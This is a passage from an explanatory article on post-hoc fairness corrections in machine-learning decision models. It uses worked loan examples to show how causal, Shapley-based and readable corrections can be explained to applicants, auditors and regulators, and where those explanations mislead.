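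"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer prices by colour and ignores race, it overcharges members of that race. If it includes race in a linear model, it can separate the two reasons for buying a red car, and its prices become counterfactually fair. Removing the protected attribute from the inputs can therefore create unfairness.

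Kusner and colleagues also predicted the first-year grades of 21,790 American law students. They believed that race and sex had affected every recorded score, so they assumed a hidden quantity, "knowledge", inferred it for each student and predicted grades from that alone. The typical error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a predictor that used all the data. This method is not a post-hoc correction, because it trains a new predictor, but an operator can design a post-hoc correction to meet the same definition of fairness.

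Counterfactual fairness treats every effect of group membership as unfair. *SPARC* (2024) calls this overly restrictive where the attribute can legitimately influence the outcome, and Chiappa and Gillam take the Berkeley admissions gap to be such a case. Path-specific fairness therefore requires only that the prediction stay the same when the attribute A changes along the paths judged unfair. Nabi and Shpitser call these paths "disallowed" in *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017). If every path is disallowed, path-specific fairness becomes counterfactual fairness.

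### A worked correction

Suppose another lender scores applicants with this formula:

Score = 0.5Q + 0.3Z − 0.1A

Q measures qualifications, Z measures the wealth of the applicant's neighbourhood, and A = 1 marks members of a religious minority. The lender believes that membership lowers Q by 0.4, because schools treated members worse, and lowers Z by 1, because landlords in richer areas turned them away. Members then score 0.6 less than others on average:

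| Path | Calculation | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 × 1 | −0.1 |
| Through neighbourhood (Z) | 0.3 × (−1) | −0.3 |
| Through qualifications (Q) | 0.5 × (−0.4) | −0.2 |
| Total | | −0.6 |

One member has Q = 5 and Z = 3, so she scores 2.5 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 3.3. The lender approves applicants who score at least 3.6. To correct her score, the lender replaces each value that an unfair path has lowered with the value she would have had as a non-member. If it considers the direct path and the path through neighbourhood unfair, it sets A to 0 and Z to 4 and leaves Q unchanged, which gives 2.5 + 1.2 = 3.7.

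| Paths judged unfair | Added to her score | Corrected score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 0.1 | 3.4 | Refused |
| Direct and neighbourhood | 0.4 | 3.7 | Approved |
| All three | 0.6 | 3.9 | Approved |

Because the model is linear, every member gains the same amount. Adding 0.4 to all members' scores has the same effect as lowering their cut-off from 3.6 to 3.2, so a lender with no causal theory could have made the same decisions using a group cut-off. The causal model gives the lender a reason for choosing 0.4 and lets it tell the applicant, "We corrected for the effect of your religion on where you could live."

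In non-linear models the correction varies from person to person. Chiappa and Gillam developed a method that infers each person's background factors, resets the protected attribute along the unfair paths and recalculates the mediators and the decision. They tested it on Berkeley records they had altered to discriminate directly against women. A model that used the discrimination predicted 71.6% of the altered decisions correctly, and one that relied only on department predicted 67.9%. Their corrected model reached 67.1%, so it had removed the direct effect and lost little of the information about departments.

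### The case for causal explanations

The argument that causal corrections are easier to explain, which lies behind sales claims like causaLens', has three premises:

1. People who ask why a decision went against them want to know its causes.
2. A causal graph identifies the causes of unequal treatment.
3. The correction removes the unfair causes and leaves the rest alone.

If all three hold, the operator can tell an applicant what was wrong and what it did about it. *Model Fairness*, a chapter of the online textbook *Applied Causal Inference*, makes the central point that a correlation can reveal a disparity but not its cause.

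#### Whether the graph identifies the causes

The lender's data may fit a different graph equally well. Perhaps schools treated both groups alike, but members of the minority were more likely to grow up in a region with poor schools. Region is then a common cause of religion and qualifications. If growing up there lowers Q by 0.8 for everyone, and members are 50 percentage points more likely to come from there, the average difference in Q is again 0.4.

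Without records of where applicants grew up, the lender cannot tell the two graphs apart. Under the second, the −0.2 that runs through qualifications is spurious, so a lender that objects to every effect of religion would add only 0.4 to members' scores, rather than the 0.6 it would add under the first. The explanation also changes from "schools held you back because of your religion" to "schools were poor where you grew up". In the second case, a non-member from the same region has the same complaint, but the correction does not raise his score.

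In *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) used US census data to analyse the gap between the shares of women and men who earn more than $50,000. With education as a common cause and working hours as a mediator, about 16 of the 19 percentage points were a direct effect of gender. When they reran the analysis with household relationship and native country as common causes, and hours and occupation as mediators, 97% of a 17-point gap was spurious, and they concluded that there was no substantial discrimination.

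The second result depends on treating relationship, which includes categories such as "husband", as coming before gender. This assumption is hard to defend. Chiappa and Gillam, using an earlier version of the same data, treated the closely related variable of marital status as a mediator on an unfair path. An operator could therefore use the same records to tell women that the gap was mostly discrimination or hardly discrimination at all, depending on where it placed one variable in the causal model.

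More data would settle only some of these disputes. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual assumptions generally cannot be falsified, even by experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same results. They advise treating a causal model as provisional.

Defenders of causal methods reply that a graph at least makes the assumptions explicit, so others can dispute them. An expert who knows the region's schools can object to an arrow in the lender's graph. If the lender gives only a cut-off of 3.2, she has no stated assumption to dispute, although the cut-off may rest on equally doubtful beliefs. This is a good argument for showing graphs to validators and regulators. Graphs help applicants less, because few of them could contest an arrow without evidence about thousands of other people.

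The lender can also use sensitivity analysis to check how much its decisions depend on the disputed assumption. Kusner and colleagues mention methods that make a predictor approximately fair under several competing models at once, and others that bound the influence of hidden variables. In the example, the applicant who scored 3.3 gets her loan whether the lender adds 0.4 or 0.6, so the lender can explain her approval without relying on the disputed assumption. A member who scored 3.1 gets a loan only under the first graph. To explain his result honestly, the lender would have to tell him that it depends on an assumption the lender cannot verify.

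#### Whether the correction removes only what is unfair

Someone has to decide which paths are unfair, because this cannot be read off the graph. Chiappa and Gillam treat the effect of sex through choice of department as fair because women chose where to apply. A critic could accept their graph and still object that schools had steered girls away from the subjects with more places.

Lam (2025), in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that such disagreements follow political lines. He says that people on the left tend to attribute disparities to unjust circumstances and so favour correcting unequal results, while people on the right tend to attribute them to individual choices and prefer rules that ignore group membership. This is a broad generalisation drawn from theories in psychology and political philosophy. But if he is even partly right, many applicants will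 reject the lender's explanation because they disagree with its values, even if they understand the causal diagram.

The correction can also remove too little or too much. Chiappa and Gillam warn that if the assumed equations do not match the process that produced the data, some of the unfair effect ends up in the inferred background factors, and the correction leaves it in place. To counter this, they add a training penalty that pushes these factors to be similar for women and men. On the census data, the corrected model was right about 79.4% of people after 15,000 training steps, against 82.7% without the correction. After 20,000 steps its accuracy fell to 74.0%, no better than a model that ignores its inputs. By then the method had removed legitimate information along with the unfair effect, so a claim to have removed only the unfair part can be false even when everyone accepts the causal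 graph and the value judgments.

### Whether race can be a cause

All these calculations estimate what would have happened if a person had belonged to another group. People sometimes change their religion, so this makes reasonable sense for the invented lender. Such an estimate is harder to interpret for race. The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that only something an experimenter could in principle manipulate can count as a cause, and no experimenter can assign a person's race.

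The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann has raised a different objection. She argues that race cannot be separated from a person's social position, because where people live, how schools treat them and what strangers expect of them are part of what it means to belong to a race in a particular society. If so, it is unclear who "the same applicant, but white" would be. Dividing a gap into one part due to race and another due to neighbourhood would then be a mistake, because the neighbourhood partly defines the racial category.

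*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that anyone who applies counterfactual fairness must first choose which imagined worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one. Two analysts who choose differently could reach different verdicts about the same applicant.

Kusner and colleagues reply that it would be counterproductive to deny that race and sex are causes. They treat "changing someone's race" as shorthand for many smaller changes, each of which may be possible on its own even if nobody could make them all at once. Researchers already make one of these changes when they send employers identical job applications under different names.

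This reply works better for some paths than for others. An experiment with names shows how a decision-maker reacts to perceived race, which corresponds to the direct arrow in a graph. It does not show what an applicant's qualifications would have been if they had grown up as a member of another race. A lender therefore has better evidence for saying "we removed the effect of treating you differently" than for saying "you would have had better qualifications". In the worked example, the first statement accounts for only 0.1 of the 0.6.

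### Removing one influence and preserving the others

Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, propose a correction that needs fewer causal assumptions. They want to remove the influence of the protected attribute on a model's output while keeping the influence of every other input as it was. The operator trains the base model *with* the protected attribute and then, for each applicant, averages the model's output over all the values that attribute could take:

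ŷ(x) = E_{A′}[f(x, A′)]

Here x is the applicant's other inputs, and A′ is a group drawn at random in proportion to its share of the population. The operator does not need to know the applicant's own group. If a quarter of the invented lender's applicants belong to the minority, the term −0.1A becomes −0.025 for everyone. Minority applicants gain 0.075 and the others lose 0.025, which removes the direct gap of 0.1 but does not change the paths through neighbourhood and qualifications.

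Grabowicz and colleagues don't simply leave the attribute out, because the model would then put more weight on its proxies, an effect they call induced discrimination. The invented lender's model would learn to penalise poor neighbourhoods more heavily, since neighbourhood would now stand in for religion as well. UMass Amherst's *How to train models that do not propagate discrimination?*, a plain-language article on the same research, gives an invented hiring example in which a model trained without race begins to take into account whether applicants attended a public or a private college.

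They also found that some methods meant to make models fair had this effect. In one simulation, the outcome depended on a single input, which was correlated with the protected attribute. A second input had no effect on the outcome. As the researchers increased the correlation between the second input and the protected attribute, models retrained with the Reductions method relied more on that input, because it helped them meet the fairness constraint with less loss of accuracy. Two other methods, including the post-hoc correction calibrated equalised odds, used the protected attribute directly, even though it had played no part in the simulated outcomes.

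Part of this finding follows from how Grabowicz and colleagues define direct discrimination, which includes any unlawful influence of the protected attribute on a decision. Where the law forbids using the attribute, a group cut-off therefore fails their test regardless of what it achieves. But the result for the irrelevant input is a problem on almost any view. A feature attribution for such a model would correctly show some applicants that the decision depended on a fact irrelevant to whether they would repay.

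On three real datasets, covering criminal records, German loans and US incomes, their correction largely preserved the influence of the inputs most closely tied to race or sex. It left a larger gap in favourable decisions between groups than most of the rival methods did, as expected of a correction that leaves the other inputs alone. The researchers had deleted 500 records of African-American defendants who did not reoffend, to make the racial bias in the criminal data easier to see. All their experiments used logistic regression, a simple type of model.

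Grabowicz and colleagues propose a correction that is unusually easy to describe. A lender can say that it removed religion and left everything else as it was. This is accurate but may reassure people too much, because if employers have underpaid members of a religious minority, salary carries that unfairness into the corrected score. Grabowicz and colleagues say the operator should correct the tainted input before correcting the decision. That requires judging which inputs are tainted, which brings back much of the causal reasoning the method was meant to reduce. They make a similar criticism of path-specific methods, which set no limit on how much influence can pass along a path once someone has declared it fair. A bank could therefore declare postcode a fair path and use it to exclude a minority.

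### How people read causal explanations

The remaining premise, that people who ask "why?" want causes, is plausible. But a refused applicant is asking about her own case, while the graph breaks down the average gap between groups. *Fair Enough?* (2023) points out that nobody can compute individual effects from observed data alone, because the same person can't be observed in two groups. When the lender tells an applicant that she would have scored 0.4 more as a non-member, that figure is an estimate that depends on the lender's equations.

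Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020), in *How causal information affects decisions*, observed that researchers had tested whether their causal methods recover the true causes, but not whether people can use the results. Much of the earlier psychology research offers limited guidance on whether people can, because, according to *Less is more*, it used small causal structures on topics new to the participants.

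Results on familiar topics are less encouraging. *Causal information changes how we reason* describes earlier experiments in which people given a causal model made worse choices than people given no information. Showing only the relevant paths improved accuracy, and extra information reduced it. Its own results suggest that this happens because people mix the diagram with their experience and existing beliefs, and may choose worse when the two seem to conflict. Applicants are likely to have strong beliefs about why their group is poorer or less often approved, so a lender's graph could easily run into the same problem. However, the experiments tested everyday choices, not judgements about fairness.

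Researchers who design such studies often assume that people need preparation to read causal graphs. *Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems* (2020) avoided the graphs because reading them might require training in statistics. *CausalXRL* (2026), which uses graphs to explain the behaviour of a game-playing program, taught participants the basics of causality and quizzed them before the main task, going over any concept they got wrong. A bank would find it impractical to teach and quiz every applicant it refuses.

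Written explanations seem to help people understand causal models. In a crowdsourced study, *Once Upon A Time In Visualization* (2020), some participants struggled with unfamiliar diagrams, and written narratives helped them understand changes in a causal system. *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) showed 240 people causal graphs about private tutoring and interest rates, with either a direct description or a story containing the same facts, and asked six questions with right answers. In the main analysis, the estimated odds of a correct answer were 1.55 times as high with stories as with descriptions, but the 95% interval ran from 0.34 to 7.10, so it could not establish whether stories helped. A secondary analysis found a benefit, which was clearest on questions about which variables to hold constant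 when estimating a total effect.

Everyone in that experiment saw a graph, so the experiment cannot show whether a graph is better than none. To take part, people also had to understand correlation and controlling for a variable, which many loan applicants would not. In a second study, 24 people could move freely between graph, description and story. They used the graph and the numbers to get an overview, and turned to the text when they were unsure of an arrow's direction or did not recognise a mechanism. This suggests giving applicants a short text with the graph, though neither study involved a fairness correction.

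Berarducci and colleagues have automated the writing of such texts. Their software calculates the direct, indirect and spurious parts of a gap, and a language model turns the figures into a report for non-specialists. When they gave a language model the raw data instead, it miscalculated the total effect and drew a wrong conclusion about a mediator, so calculating the figures separately is an improvement. They did not test whether non-specialists understand the reports. The user must also specify which variables are mediators and which are common causes. Readers of a well-written report based on their second census graph would be told that there was no substantial discrimination.

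## Explaining a decision and explaining its correction

Once an operator has corrected a model, people can ask why the system approved or refused a particular person, which calls for an output explanation, and whether and how the correction affected that decision, which calls for a correction explanation. Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* that most explanation methods describe one model at a time. Running one of these methods on the corrected model explains the decision but not the correction, though an operator may assume it explains both. Two invented loan applications show why it doesn't.

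### The same score with different decisions

A plumber applies for a loan, and the lender's model estimates that he has a 0.55 chance of repaying. To narrow a gap in approvals, the lender requires 0.60 from applicants in group A and 0.50 from those in group B. The model does not use the applicant's group.

| | If he is in group A | If he is in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.50 | 0.50 |
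| Income | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Debts | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Credit history | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Score | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Cut-off | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Decision | Refused | Approved |

If the plumber is in group A, the attribution correctly shows that his debts took 0.10 off his score, and paying some of them off might get him to 0.60. But an otherwise identical plumber in group B, with the same debts and the same attribution, gets the loan. The attribution explains the score, but the two men's outcomes differ because the lender then applied a different cut-off to each group. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes group cut-offs as a correction that leaves the trained model untouched. Details about the model therefore cannot explain why only one plumber got the loan.

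The lender could instead attribute the *decision*, treating the score and the group as its two inputs. Suppose the groups are equally large, 60% of all applicants score at least 0.50, and 40% score at least 0.60. Before the lender knows the score or group of the plumber in group B, his chance of approval is 50%. Learning his score first leaves the chance at 50%, since half of all applicants face each cut-off. Learning his group then raises it to 100%. In the other order, his group raises the chance from 50% to 60%, and his score raises it to 100%. Averaged over the two orders, his group contributes 30 percentage points and his score 20. For the plumber in group A, both contributions are negative.

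This attribution shows that group membership mattered more than the score, but it is a poor substitute for the rule. "You needed 0.60, and applicants in group B needed 0.50" is shorter, and the plumber can check it without knowing what a Shapley value is.

Some explanation methods would give him a cut-off that doesn't exist. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to a system's behaviour around a single case. In *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021) consider a system that requires more than 6 on some input from one group and more than 5 from the other. If the groups are equally large, such a method will put the cut-off at about 5.5, which is wrong for both. When they ran LIME on an example where the group with the higher cut-off made up 27% of the population, it put the cut-off much nearer to 5, so the minority got the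 less accurate explanation.

Dai and colleagues add that an importance of zero for the protected attribute "might even be alarming rather than reassuring". Many corrections work by using that attribute, so a zero can mean that the explanation has missed the correction. They also tried a partial remedy that penalises LIME when its simple model and the real system show different gaps between groups in favourable decisions. This reduced the mismatch on records from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, but they offer it mainly to start a discussion.

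### A correction that disappears from the attribution

A nurse who recently changed jobs applies to another lender. The lender adds up its scores as log-odds and approves anyone with a total above zero, which means a greater than 50% chance of repaying. Her short job tenure lowers her total. The lender has found that tenure lowers women's scores more than men's, because more women have taken career breaks. Its correction cancels tenure's contribution for every applicant, so the lender does not need to know her sex.

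| | Base model | Correction | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Debts | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Job tenure | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Total log-odds | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Probability of repaying | 0.43 | | 0.52 |
| Decision | Refused | | Approved |

An output explanation of the corrected model contains only the last column. For some purposes, that is the right explanation. If the nurse wants to know whether staying in her job would improve her score, she can see from the zero beside tenure that it would not. But the input that decided her case now has the smallest number in the list, and software that shows only the largest contributions would leave it out. She would probably conclude that her income got her the loan. Under the base model, an applicant with the same income and debts but average tenure would have received the same three numbers, so nobody could tell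 from them that the model had been corrected.

The explanation is more misleading for someone who lost out. Take a bus driver with twenty years' service whose contributions under the base model are +0.1 for income, −0.3 for debts and +0.4 for tenure. They total 0.2, which gives him a 55% chance, enough for a loan. The correction removes the 0.4, his chance falls to 45%, and the lender refuses him. The only negative entry in his output explanation is his debts. Lower debts would have helped, but the base model would have approved him with the same debts.

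The lender can recover the missing information by subtraction. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, explain a change from model A to model B by taking the difference between their attributions for the same person:

Δφ(x) = φ_B(x) − φ_A(x)

For the nurse this gives 0 for income, 0 for debts and +0.4 for tenure, as shown in the middle column of the table. The differences should add up to the change in the total, and here they do, since 0.1 − (−0.3) = 0.4. Hemmat and Fatemi use a simple attribution method that does not guarantee this, so they measure the gap between the sum of the differences and the change in the total. They tested the idea on 45 pairs of models trained on standard data about tumours, wines and handwritten digits. The models in each pair differed in technical settings such as the depth of their decision trees, so the tests did not include a fairness correction.

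Subtraction requires the lender to keep the base model and run both versions. It also gives the plumber no explanation, because his score never changed and the difference is therefore zero for every input.

### What a full correction explanation contains

The plumber is missing the rule, and the nurse is missing the effect on her score. A full correction explanation would give them both, along with some things that neither table contains. For the nurse, it might read as follows:

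- Rule: the lender cancels the contribution of job tenure for every applicant.
- Fairness target: it wants to approve equal shares of women and men, and the gap is now three percentage points.
- Data: it designed the correction using three years of applications, for which it knew the applicants' sex.
- Effect on this person: the correction raised her log-odds from −0.3 to 0.1 and turned a refusal into an approval.
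- Justification: many women have short tenure because they cared for children, and the lender thinks it wrong to hold this against them.

An auditor could check the rule, the target, the data and the effect against the lender's records, but the justification includes a judgement about what is fair. The bus driver might accept every factual item and still object that long service is a good sign in a borrower, and that nobody should lose a loan because other people's careers were interrupted. Evidence that tenure predicts repayment poorly among people who have taken career breaks would strengthen the lender's case. But the lender and the driver could agree on that evidence and still disagree about how much accuracy to give up for equal access.

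Legal writers draw a similar distinction. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), following the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri, says that an explanation identifies the main factors behind a decision, while a justification also says why the decision is right and just. On this view, explanation is part of justification. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer, who draw a sharper distinction and hold that the two differ in kind. The disagreement matters little to the lender, because on either view a longer description of the correction will not justify it.

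A stated justification also gives people something to challenge. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) describes two ways to challenge a reason: questioning whether it is valid, and offering a different reason that outweighs it, as heavy debts can outweigh a high salary. Someone could challenge the nurse's lender by showing that career breaks do not explain the difference in tenure, or could accept that they do and argue that the disadvantage to people like the bus driver matters more.

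A correction can have a complete factual account but no good justification, as the Ontario college data show. Besides the reject option, McConvey and colleagues tested a correction that looks for students whose predictions depend heavily on their group. It trains a substitute for the college's model and estimates how each student's prediction would change if their residency status were different. If the estimated change is large and the student belongs to the "unprivileged" group, the correction replaces the prediction with one made as if the student belonged to the other group.

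The correction changed 706 of 42,138 predictions, and in each of 20 runs with different random seeds, all 706 changes were for international students. The share of international students predicted to succeed rose from 91.6% to 95.6%, while the share of domestic students stayed at 75.6%. The college could therefore have given each affected student an accurate account of the rule, the target, the data and the effect, but not a reason for treating international students as the group in need of help. The procedure, like the reject option, had chosen them because there were fewer of them.

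It isn't clear that the changes helped these students, because a prediction of success takes a student off the advisers' lists. Among international students who went on to fail or leave, the share wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 56% to 77%. McConvey and colleagues note that none of the students left the list because anyone had reassessed their risk. When they set the method to treat domestic students as the disadvantaged group, because fewer of them received favourable predictions, it changed nobody's prediction. They also warn that a lower rate of favourable predictions does not prove disadvantage. Deciding who is disadvantaged requires information about the students' circumstances that the correction lacks.

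### Dividing a gap among the inputs

The nurse's table has separate columns for the base model, the correction and the corrected model. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) introduced this three-way comparison in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, but applied it to whole groups. Their *fairness Shapley values* divide the gap between two groups among the inputs, as ordinary Shapley values do with one person's score.

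Let f(x) be the model's output for a person with inputs x, let a be 0 or 1 depending on the person's group, and let p(a) be that group's share of the population. Begley and colleagues replace the output with

g_a(x) = f(x) × (−1)^a / p(a)

This makes the outputs of group 1 negative and gives both groups equal weight, however large they are. The researchers then calculate Shapley values for g in the usual way and average the results over everybody. The averages Φ obey a sum rule:

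Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φₙ = E[f(x) | a = 0] − E[f(x) | a = 1]

The right-hand side is the demographic parity gap, the difference between the groups' average outputs. The rule holds because Shapley values always add up to the difference between the result with all inputs known and the result with none known. Here, the average of g is zero when no inputs are known, because its positive and negative halves cancel, and equals the gap when all of them are known.

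In a model that adds up the contributions of its inputs, an input's fairness Shapley value is its average contribution in group 0 minus its average contribution in group 1. Suppose a lender's model predicts an average chance of repayment of 0.60 for men and 0.45 for women. The gap of 0.15 is the sum of the inputs' values, which might be 0.09 for income, 0.08 for tenure and −0.02 for debts. To study equal opportunity instead, the lender would average only over people who repaid.

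To correct a model, Begley and colleagues freeze it and train an additional term:

f_corrected(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

FRAPPÉ later used the same additive form. Because Shapley values are linear, the values for f and δ add up to the values for the corrected model, so the three explanations are always consistent. They show where the gap came from, how the correction addressed it, and how the corrected model reaches its fairer results.

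The researchers demonstrated this with a neural network that used US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, with sex as the protected attribute. In the base model, marital status contributed more to accuracy than any other input and also contributed heavily to the gap. The correction reduced the predictive power of sex, marital status and family relationship. In the corrected model, marital status still favoured one sex, but the contributions of sex and family relationship almost exactly offset those of marital status and the other inputs.

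So the gap closed because large contributions in opposite directions cancelled out. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) describes the same possibility, in which two inputs favour different groups and the model's measured bias is zero. An operator that announced "our model no longer treats men and women differently" would be right about the averages, but wrong if it meant that the model had stopped taking sex into account. A lender legally barred from taking sex into account could not deploy such a correction.

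Begley and colleagues also tested whether someone could hide unfairness from their method. They retrained the base model with a penalty for changing its output when they switched a person's recorded sex. The attribution for sex fell to zero, but the retrained model made the same prediction as before for more than 98% of people, and the demographic parity gap narrowed only from 0.193 to 0.184. Marital status and relationship had become proxies for sex, and their fairness Shapley values had risen. Retraining can shift the unfairness from one input to another, but the values will still add up to the gap.

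This result contradicts *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (Jain, Reddy and Ghosh, 2019), which treats demographic parity as equivalent to a negligible attribution for the protected attribute. Jain and colleagues trained a model to imitate COMPAS and found that race had an average absolute attribution of 0.05, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled people's races at random. A large attribution may be a useful warning, but the equivalence fails in both directions. The retrained census model had a large gap despite having no attribution for sex, and the corrected model used sex to close the gap. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* makes the related point that ordinary attributions can split the credit between a protected attribute and its proxies in a way that is technically correct but misleading about the source of the discrimination.

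Allowing the three-way comparison reduced accuracy only slightly. When Begley and colleagues limited the gap to 0.01, models with an added correction were 83.0% and 83.2% accurate under two training methods, compared with 83.2% and 83.3% for models retrained from scratch with the same methods. The main limitation of the comparison is that it explains gaps between groups, not individual decisions. The researchers call the values for individual people "less relevant" because demographic parity is a property of averages. A validator could learn from the group values that tenure accounts for about half of a gap, but the nurse would learn nothing about her own application and would still need the subtraction.

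Jain and colleagues used attributions to choose whose scores to correct. They started from a correction that picks members of one group at random and replaces their scores with the group's average outcome. Instead of picking at random, they picked the people to whose scores race contributed most. Suppose two people both score 0.9, and race contributed 0.3 to one score and 0.1 to the other. Their method would lower the first score, and the operator could give that person a reason for being selected, which random selection can't provide. On the COMPAS data, the method selected 224 of 1,555 people. The model's accuracy for African-American defendants fell from 68.0% to 64.3%, compared with 66.5% under random selection. The reason also depends on the accuracy of the attribution. Someone who benefited from race through a proxy, such as their neighbourhood, might show a small contribution from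 race and escape the correction.

### Corrections designed to be readable

A validator may want to know which people a correction affected, as well as which inputs it changed. Rida and colleagues have a general method for this. They label each record by whether the old and new models disagree about it, train a decision tree to predict those labels, and turn the tree's branches into rules. In an example with artificial loan data, four rules described the disagreements. Such rules can be readable and still make no sense to anyone who knows the subject. One of the four, for example, covered applicants with a salary above about $170,000, an education level of 6 or less and an age above 109. The ages were impossible because the researchers had simulated a change in the population by adding a fixed amount to the ages in the later part of the data.

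The method works well only when the changes are concentrated. On electricity market data, after a large and systematic shift, seven or eight rules found 82% of the disagreements between the models. When the researchers instead shuffled values among the records, about 30 rules found only half of the disagreements, and 550 rules did no better. A randomized correction would be even harder to describe with such rules.

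*Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (2024) applied such trees to fairness corrections. Its successor is the method of Di Gennaro and colleagues. They are wary of explanations added after the event, which may not reflect what the correction really does, so they make the correction itself simple enough to read. Their method, COMMOD, multiplies the base model's log-odds by a number r(x) that depends on the person's inputs:

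corrected log-odds = r(x) × original log-odds

If the multiplier r is 1, nothing changes. Any other positive value changes the model's confidence but not its decision, so a decision flips only when r is negative. The nurse's original log-odds were −0.3, and a multiplier of −1/3 would bring them to the same +0.1 as before.

The method calculates r from a handful of "concepts", each of which is a weighted sum of a few inputs. Training chooses the weights by minimising a total with four parts:

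prediction error − λ₁ × adversary's error + λ₂ × (r(x) − 1)² + λ₃ × complexity of the concepts

The adversary is a second model trained to predict each person's protected attribute from the corrected output. Training rewards the correction when the adversary is wrong, because the output then reveals less about group membership. The squared term keeps r close to 1, which discourages unnecessary changes. The complexity term favors concepts that use few inputs and don't duplicate one another. After training, the operator can apply the correction without knowing anyone's protected attribute.

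Judged by the share of predictions it changes, COMMOD works as intended. Among the fairest models of similar accuracy on data about law students, COMMOD changed 18% of predictions, FRAPPÉ changed 21%, and a method that trains a new model changed 28%. On COMPAS, COMMOD changed 6% and the new model changed 16%. Di Gennaro and colleagues also found that shallow decision trees could describe COMMOD's changes more accurately than the other methods' changes.

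Their worked example of an explanation is less convincing. On COMPAS, with race as the protected attribute and two concepts, the correction raised the parity ratio (the lower of the two racial groups' rates of positive predictions divided by the higher) from 0.60 to 0.78. Accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.62, and 8% of predictions changed. Each change either corrects a mistake or introduces one, so these figures imply that about three-quarters of the changes made a correct prediction wrong, according to the records.

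One concept depended mainly on age, and the other on a particular type of drug charge. The correction changed the prediction for every defendant in the segment described by the age concept, and for nobody outside it. This makes it clear whom the correction affected. But the aim was to reduce a racial gap, and an older defendant who asked why his prediction had changed would learn that it was because of his age. Age may differ between the racial groups in these records, which would make it useful for reducing the gap. That would explain why the method found it, but not why older defendants' predictions should be the ones to change.

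Di Gennaro and colleagues say that the age concept, which has a weight of +0.41, makes changes more likely. But in their formula a positive weight raises the multiplier r when the concept's value is positive, which should make a negative r less likely, so a reader would need to know the sign of the concept's value to interpret the weight. A negative r also reverses the ranking of the applicants it applies to. With a multiplier of −1/3, the nurse's chance rises from 43% to 52%, while the chance of an applicant who started at 5% rises to about 73%. Training discourages such results when the base model was right, but the formula allows them, and a loan officer would struggle to defend one.

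Di Gennaro and colleagues call their observations on this example preliminary. They measured how few inputs the concepts used and how little the concepts overlapped, but did not ask validators or anyone else to read them. Their evidence therefore suggests that a correction can be made simple without losing much performance. It does not yet show that experts find the simpler correction easier to understand or audit.

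### How much a correction changes output explanations

Group cut-offs leave a score's attributions unchanged, while the nurse's correction removed one of three. If an organisation has already trained its staff on what drives a model, it matters how often corrections change the ranking of those factors. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) studied this in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, using records on urinary tract infections in young children, reoffending among defendants in the COMPAS data, and serious bleeding in heart patients taking anticoagulants. They trained four types of model on each dataset and ranked the inputs by average Shapley value, then repeated this with a constraint that pushed the models towards equalised odds between Black and non-Black people.

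The constraint acted during training, so these were new models, not post-hoc corrections. The table gives the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the order stayed the same and 0 means the old order does not help predict the new one.

| | Infections (7 inputs) | Reoffending (9 inputs) | Bleeding (210 inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
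| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

Anderson and Visweswaran conclude that making a model fairer can significantly alter the ranking of its inputs, but their statistical test gives weak support for this. They count the ranking as changed when the test fails to rule out a correlation of zero between the rankings before and after the model is made fairer. That failure is not evidence of change, and it happens easily with only seven inputs.

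The formula for the correlation makes this concrete. If d is the number of places each input moves and n is the number of inputs, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

With seven inputs, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a Spearman correlation of 1 − 12/336, or 0.96. Moving one input by two places, which shifts two others by one place each, gives 0.89. At the stricter of their two significance levels, Anderson and Visweswaran class 0.89 as a changed ranking for the infection data. Yet with 210 inputs, they class the neural network's result of 0.76 for non-Black heart patients as stable. The labels depend more on the number of inputs than on how far the inputs moved.

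The correlations themselves are more informative. For logistic regression, the simplest model, the order hardly changed. The lowest correlation, 0.61, comes from a neural network that detected 52% of infections before the constraint and about 1% afterwards. No hospital would use such a model, so its explanations matter little. The 0.67 for reoffending is better evidence because that network still worked to some extent, with its accuracy falling from 74% to 65%. The changes could also differ by race. For the random forest on the reoffending data, the correlation was 0.72 among Black defendants and 0.87 among everyone else, so an explanation that staff had learned before the constraint would have been more out of date for Black defendants.

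Retraining alone can change the ranking of a model's inputs, so some of this movement may be unrelated to the fairness constraint. Comparing one base model with one constrained model cannot separate the two effects. A post-hoc correction avoids this problem by keeping the base model fixed.

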